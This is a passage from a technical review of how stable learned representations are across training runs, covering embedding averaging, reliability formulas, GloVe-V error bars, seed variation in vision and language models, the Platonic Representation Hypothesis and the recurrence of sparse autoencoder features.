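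The damage is usually less extreme in 300 dimensions, but still large compared with the noise that averaging should remove. If two runs contain the same space in random orientations, averaging their raw vectors adds an error of about 0.04 to the cosine between two unrelated words. Averaging more runs increases this error towards 0.06.

Rettenmeier therefore rotates one space onto the other with orthogonal Procrustes before averaging. Let a and b be the aligned vectors of one word from two runs, and a′ and b′ those of another word, all of length 1. The dot product of the averaged vectors is

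½(a · a′ + b · b′) − ¼(a − b) · (a′ − b′)

The first part is the average of the two cosines. The second depends on how much the word vectors still differ between runs after alignment, and it averages to zero over many pairs of words. In Rettenmeier's tests, averaging two spaces reduced the standard deviation of the cosines by a factor of 1.28 to 1.39, close to the √2 (1.41) expected from averaging two independent errors.

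Averaging also shortens the vectors. If a word's two aligned unit vectors have a cosine of 0.8, their average has a length of 0.95. Cosine similarity divides by length, so cosines in the averaged space are higher, by 1 to 22 per cent on average in these tests. Rettenmeier calls this increase a bias, but the cosines of single runs are arguably too low, because noise pushes the vectors of related words apart.

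Whichever view is right, averaging raises the cosines of noisy words most, which can change a ranking. Suppose a word has an average cosine of 0.60 with one candidate and 0.58 with another. After alignment, the word's own vectors from different runs have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, as do the first candidate's, while the second candidate's have a cosine of 0.7. If the noise in different words is independent, the cosines in the averaged space are about 0.63 and 0.65, so the noisier candidate now ranks first. Cosines from averaged spaces are therefore not comparable with those from single runs.

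To combine more than two runs, Rettenmeier averages the spaces in pairs, then averages the results in pairs, so 128 spaces become 64, then 32, and eventually one. Rettenmeier had first tried rotating all the spaces onto a randomly chosen one, but the result depended heavily on the choice. Two pairwise averages of spaces trained on English Wikipedia, each built from 32 runs of a single algorithm (fastText, word2vec or GloVe), can be very similar. In the printed example, they share nine of the ten nearest neighbours of "momentum".

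Greater stability did not always bring greater accuracy. In all six languages tested, averages of eight GloVe runs scored 1.1 to 6.4 points higher on analogy questions than single runs. For fastText, the change ranged from a gain of 8.1 points in Finnish to a loss of 3.9 in Chinese. Rettenmeier also compared averaged vectors with averaged results on SemEval-2020 Task 1, the competition to detect changes in word meaning. The table gives the rank correlation with human judgements of how much words had changed, using bootstrap samples and averages of 32 runs.

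| Method | Single runs | Averaged vectors | Averaged results |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.467 | 0.465 | 0.485 |
| GloVe | 0.223 | 0.311 | 0.275 |
| fastText | 0.408 | 0.483 | 0.448 |

Averaging the results helped a little with every method. Averaging the vectors helped more with GloVe and fastText but not with word2vec. When the runs used shuffled copies of the full corpus, averaging the vectors helped only fastText. Rettenmeier considers averaged vectors from bootstrap samples the most promising, but each language had only 30 to 50 test words, so the differences between the two ways of averaging may be due to chance. With all three methods, single runs on bootstrap samples did worse than single runs on the full corpus, which supports Hellrich and Hahn's objection that resampling discards information.

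### How many runs are enough

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average. If a single run has reliability ρ₁, the average of K runs has reliability

ρ_K = Kρ₁ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ₁)

The formula follows from defining reliability as a share of variance. Averaging K runs divides the noise variance by K and leaves the real differences between items unchanged. If a single run has a reliability of 0.5, four runs give 2/2.5, or 0.8, and nine give 4.5/5, or 0.9. Reaching 0.99 would take 99 runs, so the first few runs raise reliability far more than later ones.

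Li and Ni used eight seeds to estimate the single-run reliability of two scores of how difficult each CIFAR-100 training image is for a classifier. The estimate was 0.58 for a score that measures the size of the error early in training, and 0.84 for one that measures how much the probability of the correct class fluctuates. By the formula, reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take seven runs for the first score and two for the second. A fixed rule of five seeds would therefore use too few runs for the first score and more than necessary for the second.

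The formula assumes that the errors of different runs are independent and average to zero for each item. It also needs a good estimate of ρ₁, which two or three runs may not provide. Poor reliability estimates can also distort correlations corrected for noise, because the usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Li and Ni used two seeds and about 500 images per class. Some of their estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative, and the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1 in 70 of the 100 classes.

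Two scores from the same run may also share its errors, which makes them look more closely related than they are. In Li and Ni's study, the errors correlated at 0.28. They avoided the problem by taking the two scores from different seeds, which gave a correlation of 0.64 before correction and 0.88 after it. The same precaution makes sense when a study correlates, for example, the bias scores of words with their measured change of meaning.

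### Error bars from a single GloVe model

Training 50 models may be too expensive for a large corpus. GloVe-V, the method of Vallebueno and colleagues, estimates uncertainty from one trained GloVe model instead. GloVe tries to make

log Xᵢⱼ ≈ wᵢ · vⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ

where X is the table of co-occurrence counts, w a word vector, v a context vector, and b and c the constants. GloVe-V holds everything except wᵢ at its trained value, so each context word that occurs near word i supplies one observation for a weighted linear regression. The weight f is 1 for pairs that occur at least 100 times and (X/100)^¾ for rarer ones, so a pair that occurs five times has a weight of 0.11.

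Standard regression theory gives the uncertainty of the estimate. If eⱼ is the remaining error for context word j, n the number of context words and d the number of dimensions, then

σᵢ² = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ)eⱼ² / (n − d)

and the covariance matrix of the word vector, which describes its uncertainty in every direction, is

Σᵢ = σᵢ² (Σ f(Xᵢⱼ)vⱼvⱼᵀ)⁻¹

Suppose, in one dimension, that a word has three context words with vectors 1, 2 and 3, all with weight 1, and that log X minus the constants is 0.9, 2.2 and 2.9. The best value for w is (0.9 + 4.4 + 8.7)/14 = 1.0. The errors are −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, so σ² is 0.06/2 = 0.03. The variance of w is 0.03/14, which gives a standard error of 0.046. With six context words that repeat the same pattern, the standard error would fall to 0.029. Rare words usually have fewer context words, which is one reason their vectors are less certain.

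GloVe-V then uses the delta method to calculate the resulting uncertainty in cosines and bias scores. If g lists how fast a score changes as each coordinate of a word's vector changes, that word contributes gᵀΣg to the variance of the score, and the contributions of different words are added together. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.8, and one of them has a standard error of 0.05 in every direction. Changing that vector's length doesn't change the cosine, but a small sideways move toward the other vector raises it by about 0.6 times the distance moved. The cosine therefore has a standard error of about 0.03. For more complicated scores, researchers can instead draw many random vectors from the estimated distribution and recalculate the score for each draw.

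### Conclusions that changed

Vallebueno and colleagues applied GloVe-V to American texts from 1900 to 1999 and found that several apparent differences were too uncertain to support a conclusion:

- When they ranked health-care occupations by similarity to "doctor", they could not separate the top three statistically, or those in fourth to tenth place. For "surgeon" and "dentist", the difference had a p-value of 0.10.
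- On a test of how well the vectors capture four kinds of relation between words, GloVe scored above random guessing on all four, but significantly so on only two.
- The WEAT effect linking men with careers and women with family was larger than those linking men with mathematics or science and women with the arts. Only the difference from mathematics was significant.
- Asian surnames were closer than White surnames to words that portray people as outsiders, such as "devious" and "bizarre". But the size of this bias depended on which names the team used, and the most frequent ones exaggerated it. When they estimated the bias separately for each decade, they found no significant trend.

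The surname result matters because researchers often drop rare surnames as too noisy. The frequent surnames that remain include those of historical figures such as Mao, who are not typical of people with Asian surnames. GloVe-V lets researchers keep the rare surnames and include their extra uncertainty in the result.

A difference that isn't significant may still be real, so these results don't show that "surgeon" and "dentist" are equally close to "doctor". Some of the significant differences might also disappear after retraining, because GloVe-V measures only part of the uncertainty.

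### The dispute over the document bootstrap

Vallebueno and colleagues object to using the document bootstrap for significance tests. The bootstrap treats the corpus as a random sample from a larger population of documents, but GloVe fits word co-occurrences, not documents. They argue that this mismatch can make the estimated uncertainty too low or too high. A rare word that many documents use in the same way has similar counts in every bootstrap sample, so its cosines look certain even if GloVe fits those few counts badly. A word that occurs often, but only in a few documents, looks uncertain because many samples lose most of its occurrences, even if GloVe fits the full counts well.

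The GloVe-V paper compared its method with the bootstrap by training 100 GloVe models on bootstrap samples and calculating standard errors for the cosines of 1,600 word pairs. The GloVe-V standard errors depended more strongly on word frequency than the bootstrap ones. GloVe-V also took much less computation, because the bootstrap required training 100 models, each of which took about 40 minutes on 48 processor cores.

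This objection, like Hellrich and Hahn's objection to resampling, is weaker when a claim is about the people who wrote the texts. A historian of a court needs to know if a word's neighbours depend on three long opinions, however well GloVe fits the counts. Vallebueno and colleagues accept that the bootstrap is useful for checking sensitivity to particular documents, and GloVe-V for tests on a fixed corpus.

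GloVe-V assumes that the errors for different context words are independent, although a single long document can raise many counts together. The errors also include whatever a few hundred dimensions can't reproduce, and more text would not necessarily remove that part.

| | Retraining with new seeds | Document bootstrap | GloVe-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Fixed | Vary | Fixed |
| Random choices in training | Vary | Vary, unless the researcher fixes the seed | Fixed |
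| Context vectors | Vary | Vary | Fixed |
| Settings, such as dimensions | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Models to train | Several | Often 50 or more | One |

GloVe-V doesn't measure differences between seeds, because it holds the context vectors from one run fixed. Another seed could produce different context vectors, and therefore a cosine outside the first run's interval. A researcher can check this by training a few more models with different seeds and comparing the spread of their cosines with the GloVe-V interval.

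The method works only for words that have more context words than the vectors have dimensions. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, such words made up 36 per cent of the vocabulary with 300 dimensions and 96 per cent with 50. The method also works only for GloVe. The team tried a Bayesian method for SGNS, but training went badly, and the estimated standard deviations were 10 to 100 times as large as the vectors' average coordinates.

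### When an average misleads

Averaging removes only errors that differ between runs. The false male bias that Valentini and colleagues found in shuffled text remained after averaging because every run had it. Likewise, no bootstrap sample can include documents that the archive never collected. In both cases, more runs reduce the spread of the average without bringing the average closer to the truth.

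An average can also hide disagreement between conditions. Li and Ni compared two small language models, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, on science questions. Qwen was 3.8 points behind when the prompt contained no solved examples and 16.6 points ahead when it contained two. The average puts Qwen 6.4 points ahead, which doesn't match either result. Averaging makes sense over differences that don't matter to the claim, such as the wording of the instructions, but not over conditions that change the answer.

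Networks trained from different random seeds can reach distinct solutions, even though seeds are usually treated as differences that don't matter. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) trained small networks to add numbers, either normally or in modular arithmetic, where the count returns to the start after a fixed maximum, as on a clock. Each number had its own learned vector, and all training began from small random values. In one modular run, the vectors formed a ring on which 20 followed 1 and 39 followed 20. Across ten seeds per task, the vectors settled into patterns with different frequencies, so different numbers ended up as neighbours.

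Yao and colleagues did not average their runs, but a simplified example shows what averaging would do. Suppose one run places the numbers 0 to 9 evenly around a circle in order, and another places them in steps of seven: 0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, 9, 6, 3. In each run, the cosine between two numbers depends only on the difference between them, counting 9 and 0 as one apart.

| Distance between the numbers | Cosine in run A | Cosine in run B | Average |
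|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.25 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every number has two nearest neighbours in each run, but four equally near ones in the average. Odd and even numbers also seem to lie close to each other in the average, a pattern that neither run contains. Aligning the vectors first doesn't help, because the matrix BAᵀ that Procrustes uses is zero here and every rotation fits equally badly.

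These were toy tasks with several equally good solutions, and ordinary text may rarely produce such a clean split. Still, researchers can easily check for one by comparing the runs in pairs before averaging them. If the runs fall into groups that agree internally but not with each other, researchers can describe each group separately and report how many runs it contains.

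## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same geometry?

Researchers who study a large network usually have only one trained copy, and they often assume that any well-trained network would have learned the same geometry. That assumption combines two claims. One is that retraining with the same recipe and a different seed gives the same geometry. The other is that different models converge on one geometry, even if one learns from text and another from images. If all capable models shared a geometry, two runs of one capable model would too. But two runs might agree only because they have the same architecture and training data, so their agreement doesn't show that different models converge.

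### Vision networks with different starting weights

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of each of three image classifiers. Copies of the same classifier were trained on the same images in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The team ran 1,000 test images from ten categories through each network and measured the distance between the activations for every pair of images. For each layer, they correlated one network's 499,500 distances with another's and squared the correlation to get the share of variance that the two networks have in common.

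| Design | Training images | Accuracy | Lowest shared variance in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C | CIFAR-10 | 84.4 to 85.9% | 44% |
| All-CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 77.6 to 79.0% | 71% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet, a much larger collection | 58.1% on average | 62% |

The first layers were very similar, and agreement fell in deeper layers, although in AlexNet it rose back to 84 per cent in the layer before the output. Changing only the starting weights altered the distances about as much as training on entirely different images of the same categories. The figures also depend on the distance measure, and the 44 per cent for All-CNN-C rises to 74 per cent with ordinary Euclidean distance. Li and Ni's correlation of 0.823 between the distances in different runs of ResNet-18 corresponds to a shared variance of 68 per cent, which is in the same range.

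Most of the disagreement was about single images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category and compared the distances between the ten averages, the shared variance in the last layer of All-CNN-C was 88 per cent. Averaging cancels some of the differences between individual images, but averages of randomly grouped images usually agreed less well, so cancellation doesn't fully explain the result. A claim that a network represents cats as closer to dogs than to trucks would therefore probably survive retraining, but a claim that it represents one photograph of a cat as closer to a second than to a third might not.

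Training made the networks less alike. Agreement between their last layers was high after the first pass through the images and fell as accuracy rose. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the shared variance from 44 per cent to at most 65 per cent. Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and basing conclusions on groups of them.

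Another vision study, *Visual perception of liquids*, found closer agreement. It reports training one design 100 times, with new starting weights and a new order of examples each time. The networks converged on very similar activity, with a centred kernel alignment (CKA) just below 1 in the first layer. The first layers also agreed in the study by Mehrer and colleagues, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. CKA can also miss differences in a space's weaker directions.

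### Fifty runs of a language model

The PolyPythias models are among the few public sets of repeated runs for language models that generate text. They include ten runs at each of five sizes, and each new seed changed both the starting weights and the grouping of the training text into batches.

Van der Wal and colleagues studied the representations with probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Seven probes performed tasks such as tagging parts of speech, recognising names and judging sentiment. For each task, the team measured how accurate the probe was, how compactly it could encode the answers, and how far it rotated between successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the same run. All three measures changed in similar ways over training in different runs. The probes improved most between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and the rotation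 between checkpoints eventually fell to about 20 degrees.

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the representations remain similar across seeds, but none of these measures compares one run's space directly with another's. Stretching some axes, for example, might hardly affect a probe but could change many nearest neighbours. The results support the claim that a simple classifier can read a word's part of speech from any normal run, but they don't show that the same words lie close together in every run.

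*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports using CKA to compare the layers within each model, and the resulting similarity patterns correlated above 0.99 across three seeds. This doesn't show that the layers themselves match across seeds, because layer 3 can resemble layer 4 in each of two runs without layer 3 of one run resembling layer 3 of the other.

The PolyPythias runs agreed only moderately in their answers to multiple-choice questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. At that level, two runs would choose the same answer about 62 per cent of the time on a question with four equally popular answers. Kappa had been higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models still performed poorly. The team suspects that the models were all choosing the same wrong default answer,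 so agreement between runs does not always show that they have learned something true.

In two of the ten largest models, seeds 3 and 4, training error suddenly jumped and final accuracy was unusually low. None of the 40 smaller models was an outlier by the same criterion. In the two failed runs, statistics of the weights, such as their variance, became abnormal long before accuracy dropped. But predicting final accuracy reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so these early signs would not have saved much computing time. It is best to look for such failures before averaging over seeds and to report them separately.

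### Whether larger models agree more across seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the KL divergence to compare the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias seeds at each size. Agreement went through four phases:

- Until about step 16, every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability, and agreement hardly changed.
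- Between steps 16 and 256, the models learned how common each token is and became much more alike.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context in different ways, and agreement fell sharply even though every model was improving.
- After step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began.

One of the five seeds, seed 3, failed at 410 million parameters. That failure should have lowered agreement among the largest models, so it can't explain why larger models agreed more.

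Common words and function words such as "the" and "of" ended with similar probabilities in every run. For rare tokens, the runs' probabilities differed more after training than before, and nouns, verbs and adjectives also varied more than function words. So predictions were least stable for the kinds of words whose meanings researchers usually want to study. But these results describe only outputs, and as the earlier theorem showed, nearly equal outputs don't guarantee similar representations.

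The evidence from inside networks is mixed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) follows the development of attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words, in Pythia models of 14, 70 and 160 million parameters. Two models of different sizes developed more similarly when both were larger, but models of the same size trained from different seeds varied more as size increased. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) compares small language models trained on artificial grammars from 30 seeds. Training first on part of a grammar made the runs more alike, as measured by CKA, in two-layer models but not in four-layer ones. By contrast, Nielsen and colleagues found wider networks agreed more closely in both outputs and representations.

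Scale therefore seems to make language models' outputs agree more, at least up to 410 million parameters, but its effect on their geometry is unclear. All these models are tiny by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another team trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model ten times, but those checkpoints were not public.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are shadows of the same world.

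Their main measure is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mKNN), the neighbour overlap defined earlier, averaged over all items. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten images nearest to the image in the vision model's space and the ten captions nearest to the caption in the language model's space. The overlap measures how many pairs appear in both sets of ten.

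Huh and colleagues found that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models. The highest similarity score, measured on images and their captions, was about 0.16 out of 1, and the team leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that performed well on more tasks were more alike in which images they placed close together. These models differed in architecture, objective and data, so this experiment does not test retraining.

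They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger models are more likely to include the best solution among those they can learn, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for models that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data and ideal training, the vectors f(a) and f(b) of two observations satisfy

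f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant

where PMI is the measure of co-occurrence from the first section. If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, the PMI of two images equals that of their captions. Both models then learn the same dot products up to a constant, and therefore the same distances. Here one set of vectors represents both members of each pair, so only rotations and reflections remain free, unlike in SGNS.

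The weak point is the assumption that images and captions match one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no single image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect such missing information to limit how far models can converge.

### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger and colleagues argued in February 2026 that larger models can seem more alike simply because they are wider and deeper. By the earlier formula for chance agreement, unrelated random vectors for 1,024 items have a CKA of 0.43 at 768 dimensions and 0.80 at 4,096. Real activations are less evenly spread than random vectors, so the effect of width is usually smaller. The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 here.

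Deeper models tend to get higher similarity scores by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The highest of 100 independent random scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2. The effect is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers resemble each other, so their scores are not independent.

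Null calibration corrects for both by extending the shuffling check described earlier. The researcher applies each shuffle to all of one model's layers and finds the highest score again. The results of many shuffles give a threshold τ that unrelated items would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the real score s is below the threshold. Suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, and a larger model has a CKA of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.625. Both have a calibrated score of 0.20, so the apparent improvement disappears.

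Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, and measured how strongly each score rose with the language model's ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All dot products | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | Which items are the ten nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

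Much of the trend disappeared in the global measures, but it persisted in mKNN, which measures the overlap between nearest neighbours. Items had the same neighbours across models, but the distances between those neighbours differed. The team therefore proposed the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

The case against global convergence is not settled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating the maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. The threshold comes from the layers that agree most by chance, which may not be the layers that give the real score. For the LLaMA-1 models, this calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead calibrated CKA at a fixed middle or final layer, the trend kept its original direction.

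Shuffling items also doesn't measure how much similarity comes from architecture alone, and studies of untrained networks give conflicting results. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) corrects CKA for its estimation bias and finds the opposite, with an average of 0.46 for untrained models and much higher values for trained ones. The correction might explain the conflict, but so might differences in the models and test inputs. Until this is resolved, a high CKA between trained networks is weak evidence that they learned the same thing from their data.

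### Shared relations and shared distances

mKNN and CKA differ in two ways. mKNN looks at small neighbourhoods and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole space and depends on them. In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated these differences using the same 204 pairs of models.

One global measure compares minimum spanning trees instead of distances. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all items with the smallest total length. A tree over 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, this score rose with model ability much as mKNN did, and both scores were above chance for all 204 pairs.

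They then compared the lengths of shared links too, after adjusting for the overall scale of each space. The more a link's length differs between the models, the less weight it gets, and a smaller tolerance makes the weight fall faster. If a link is 10 per cent longer in one model, its weight is 0.91 at a tolerance of 1, 0.39 at 0.1 and almost zero at 0.01.

| Tolerance | Score kept, nearest neighbours | Score kept, spanning tree |
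|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall because a stricter tolerance lowers every imperfect weight. The flatter increase with model ability is better evidence. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

The fall to 6 per cent makes the distances look more different than they are. The nearest-neighbour percentages are close to what we would expect if the lengths of shared links differed by about 17 per cent on average, with small differences more common than large ones. Two runs of one model might also fail to match within a tolerance of 0.01. The study can't rule this out because it only compared language models with image or video models.

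The evidence for global agreement is also weaker than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because replacing a longer link with that one would shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that the models' trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with k = 1. The trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but the number showed no clear trend with model size.

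Local agreement depends on how many items the researcher includes. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million but still compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours. The score between images and captions fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With few items, a red car's nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car. With millions, it may be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model. The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1 per cent of the collection, so the agreement measured among 1,024 items is agreement about broad categories.

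Two models trained on the same kind of data agreed much better than a vision model and a language model did. Two language models of different sizes, or two vision models, still had agreement scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Longer captions increased the agreement between images and text, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that although earlier models with better results on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed more with vision models, recent models did not follow this trend.

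### Agreement on average and the neighbours of one item

Convergence on shared neighbours is compatible with the unstable neighbour lists of word embeddings. At a score of 0.16, a vision model and a language model share on average 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, out of 1,024 items. The three word2vec runs described earlier shared more, an average of four out of ten for "international", from a vocabulary about ten times as large. The score of 0.16 looks high to researchers who study convergence because they compare it with the chance level of 0.01, while those who interpret a word's neighbours compare 0.40 with perfect agreement and find it low.

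An average over many items can also be precise when the results for individual items vary widely. Suppose each of an item's ten neighbours independently has a 16 per cent chance of appearing in the other model's list. The average over 1,024 items then has a standard error of about 0.004, so it is clearly above chance. But the two models' lists would have no neighbours in common for 17 per cent of the items, and four or more in common for only 6 per cent. The average supports the claim that the two models organise the collection in related ways, but not an interpretation of any one item's list.

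The same caution applies to words in large language models. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares a word's nearest neighbours in one model's activations with the consensus of other models. The two lists shared 51 per cent of the five nearest neighbours and 56 per cent of the 200 nearest. This overlap is far above chance, but almost half the words in a list would still change with the choice of model. The study compares different models, so it doesn't measure how much a list would change if someone retrained the same one.

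*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't show what a representation stands for, even when networks agree perfectly. If photographs of wolves usually contain snow, separately trained networks could all place those photographs close together because of the snow. The photographs would then stay close together after every retraining, but a researcher who took this as evidence that the networks share a concept of wolves would be wrong.

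## Do the features found inside a network recur

Similarity scores compare whole spaces, but researchers often want to know which properties a network encodes and where. One popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the first network's activations. It breaks each activation vector into a few directions, or features, that people can try to interpret.

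Retraining can mean training a new SAE on the same network, or retraining the network itself and then training an SAE on it. Most of the evidence concerns new SAEs on a fixed network, which tests the SAEs more than the network.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use SAEs because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Let h be an activation vector. The SAE's encoder turns h into a list z of feature strengths, usually many more than h has coordinates, and its decoder uses them to rebuild h:

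z = σ(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The matrices W and the constants b are what the SAE learns. Each column of W_d is a direction in the network's space, normally of length 1, and these columns are the features. The function σ makes most of the strengths zero and none of them negative. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty(z)

In the older ReLU design, σ is ReLU and the penalty is the sum of the strengths. The newer TopK design keeps only the k largest strengths and needs no penalty. For example, with 16,384 features and k = 64, each activation becomes a sum of at most 64 directions plus a constant.

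### Matching the features of two runs

Two SAEs trained on the same network describe the same space, so researchers can compare their features by cosine without aligning anything. But the features come in no particular order, so they first have to find out which feature in one SAE corresponds to which in the other. Suppose SAE A has two features, SAE B has two, and their cosines are:

| | B1 | B2 |
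|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Matching each feature in A to its nearest counterpart in B pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total cosine similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because their total of 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65 is higher than the 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10 from pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2.

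In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) apply this algorithm twice, once to the encoder's vectors and once to the decoder's. They count a feature as shared only if both assignments give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

Unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by rotating one SAE's features at random, and no pair then reached 0.7. They also found that matched features were usually active on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90.

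Requiring one-to-one matches usually makes little difference, but requiring the encoder vectors to match as well can make a large one. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. In one setting, 48 per cent of features had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7 per cent met Paulo and Belrose's stricter definition.

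### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30 per cent of them. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42 per cent. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

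Some features recurred almost exactly, such as one for adverbs of frequency like "often" (average cosine 0.97). Others had no real counterpart. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine between them was 0.10. The country-name feature had a good explanation, so features that people can interpret may still be missing from the next run.

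Overlap fell when the SAE had more features or a larger k, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, overlap was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs.

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg reported much higher agreement in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained TopK SAEs of three widths (numbers of features) on the vectors that a Gemini model assigns to whole texts, then retrained each with one other seed. The share of features with a match was 91.8 per cent at a width of 512, 87.0 per cent at 4,096 and 54.5 per cent at 32,768.

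These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose. Both studies use a threshold of 0.7, but Peng and colleagues apply it only to the decoder vectors, which makes a match easier. Agreement also falls as SAEs get wider, so little can be inferred about an SAE with 131,000 features from one with 512. At the one width that both studies tested, 32,768, the figures are 54.5 and 42 per cent, but the studies also used different networks.

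The percentage of features that match falls as the SAE grows, but the number of matches rises, from 470 to 3,564 and then 17,856. A larger SAE therefore contains more features that recur and more that do not.

Other studies give an even wider range. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counts a pair only if each feature is the other's nearest neighbour. All the results below use a cosine threshold of 0.7.

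| Study | Network | Features per SAE | What must match | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 512 to 32,768 | Decoder | 91.8% to 54.5% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder, in both other seeds | 64% at k = 64, 3% at k = 256 |
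| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Encoder and decoder | Under 2% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Several language models | 8 times the network's dimensions | Mutual nearest neighbours | 1.1% to 3.9% |

The matching rule does not explain all of this. Lim and colleagues and Jedryszek and Crook studied the same layer of the same network. Even when Jedryszek and Crook compared only decoder vectors, fewer than 10 per cent of features had a match, whereas 64 per cent did for Lim and colleagues at k = 64. Lim and colleagues used SAEs half as wide and trained each on a billion tokens in the same order, which they suspect makes features easier to match.

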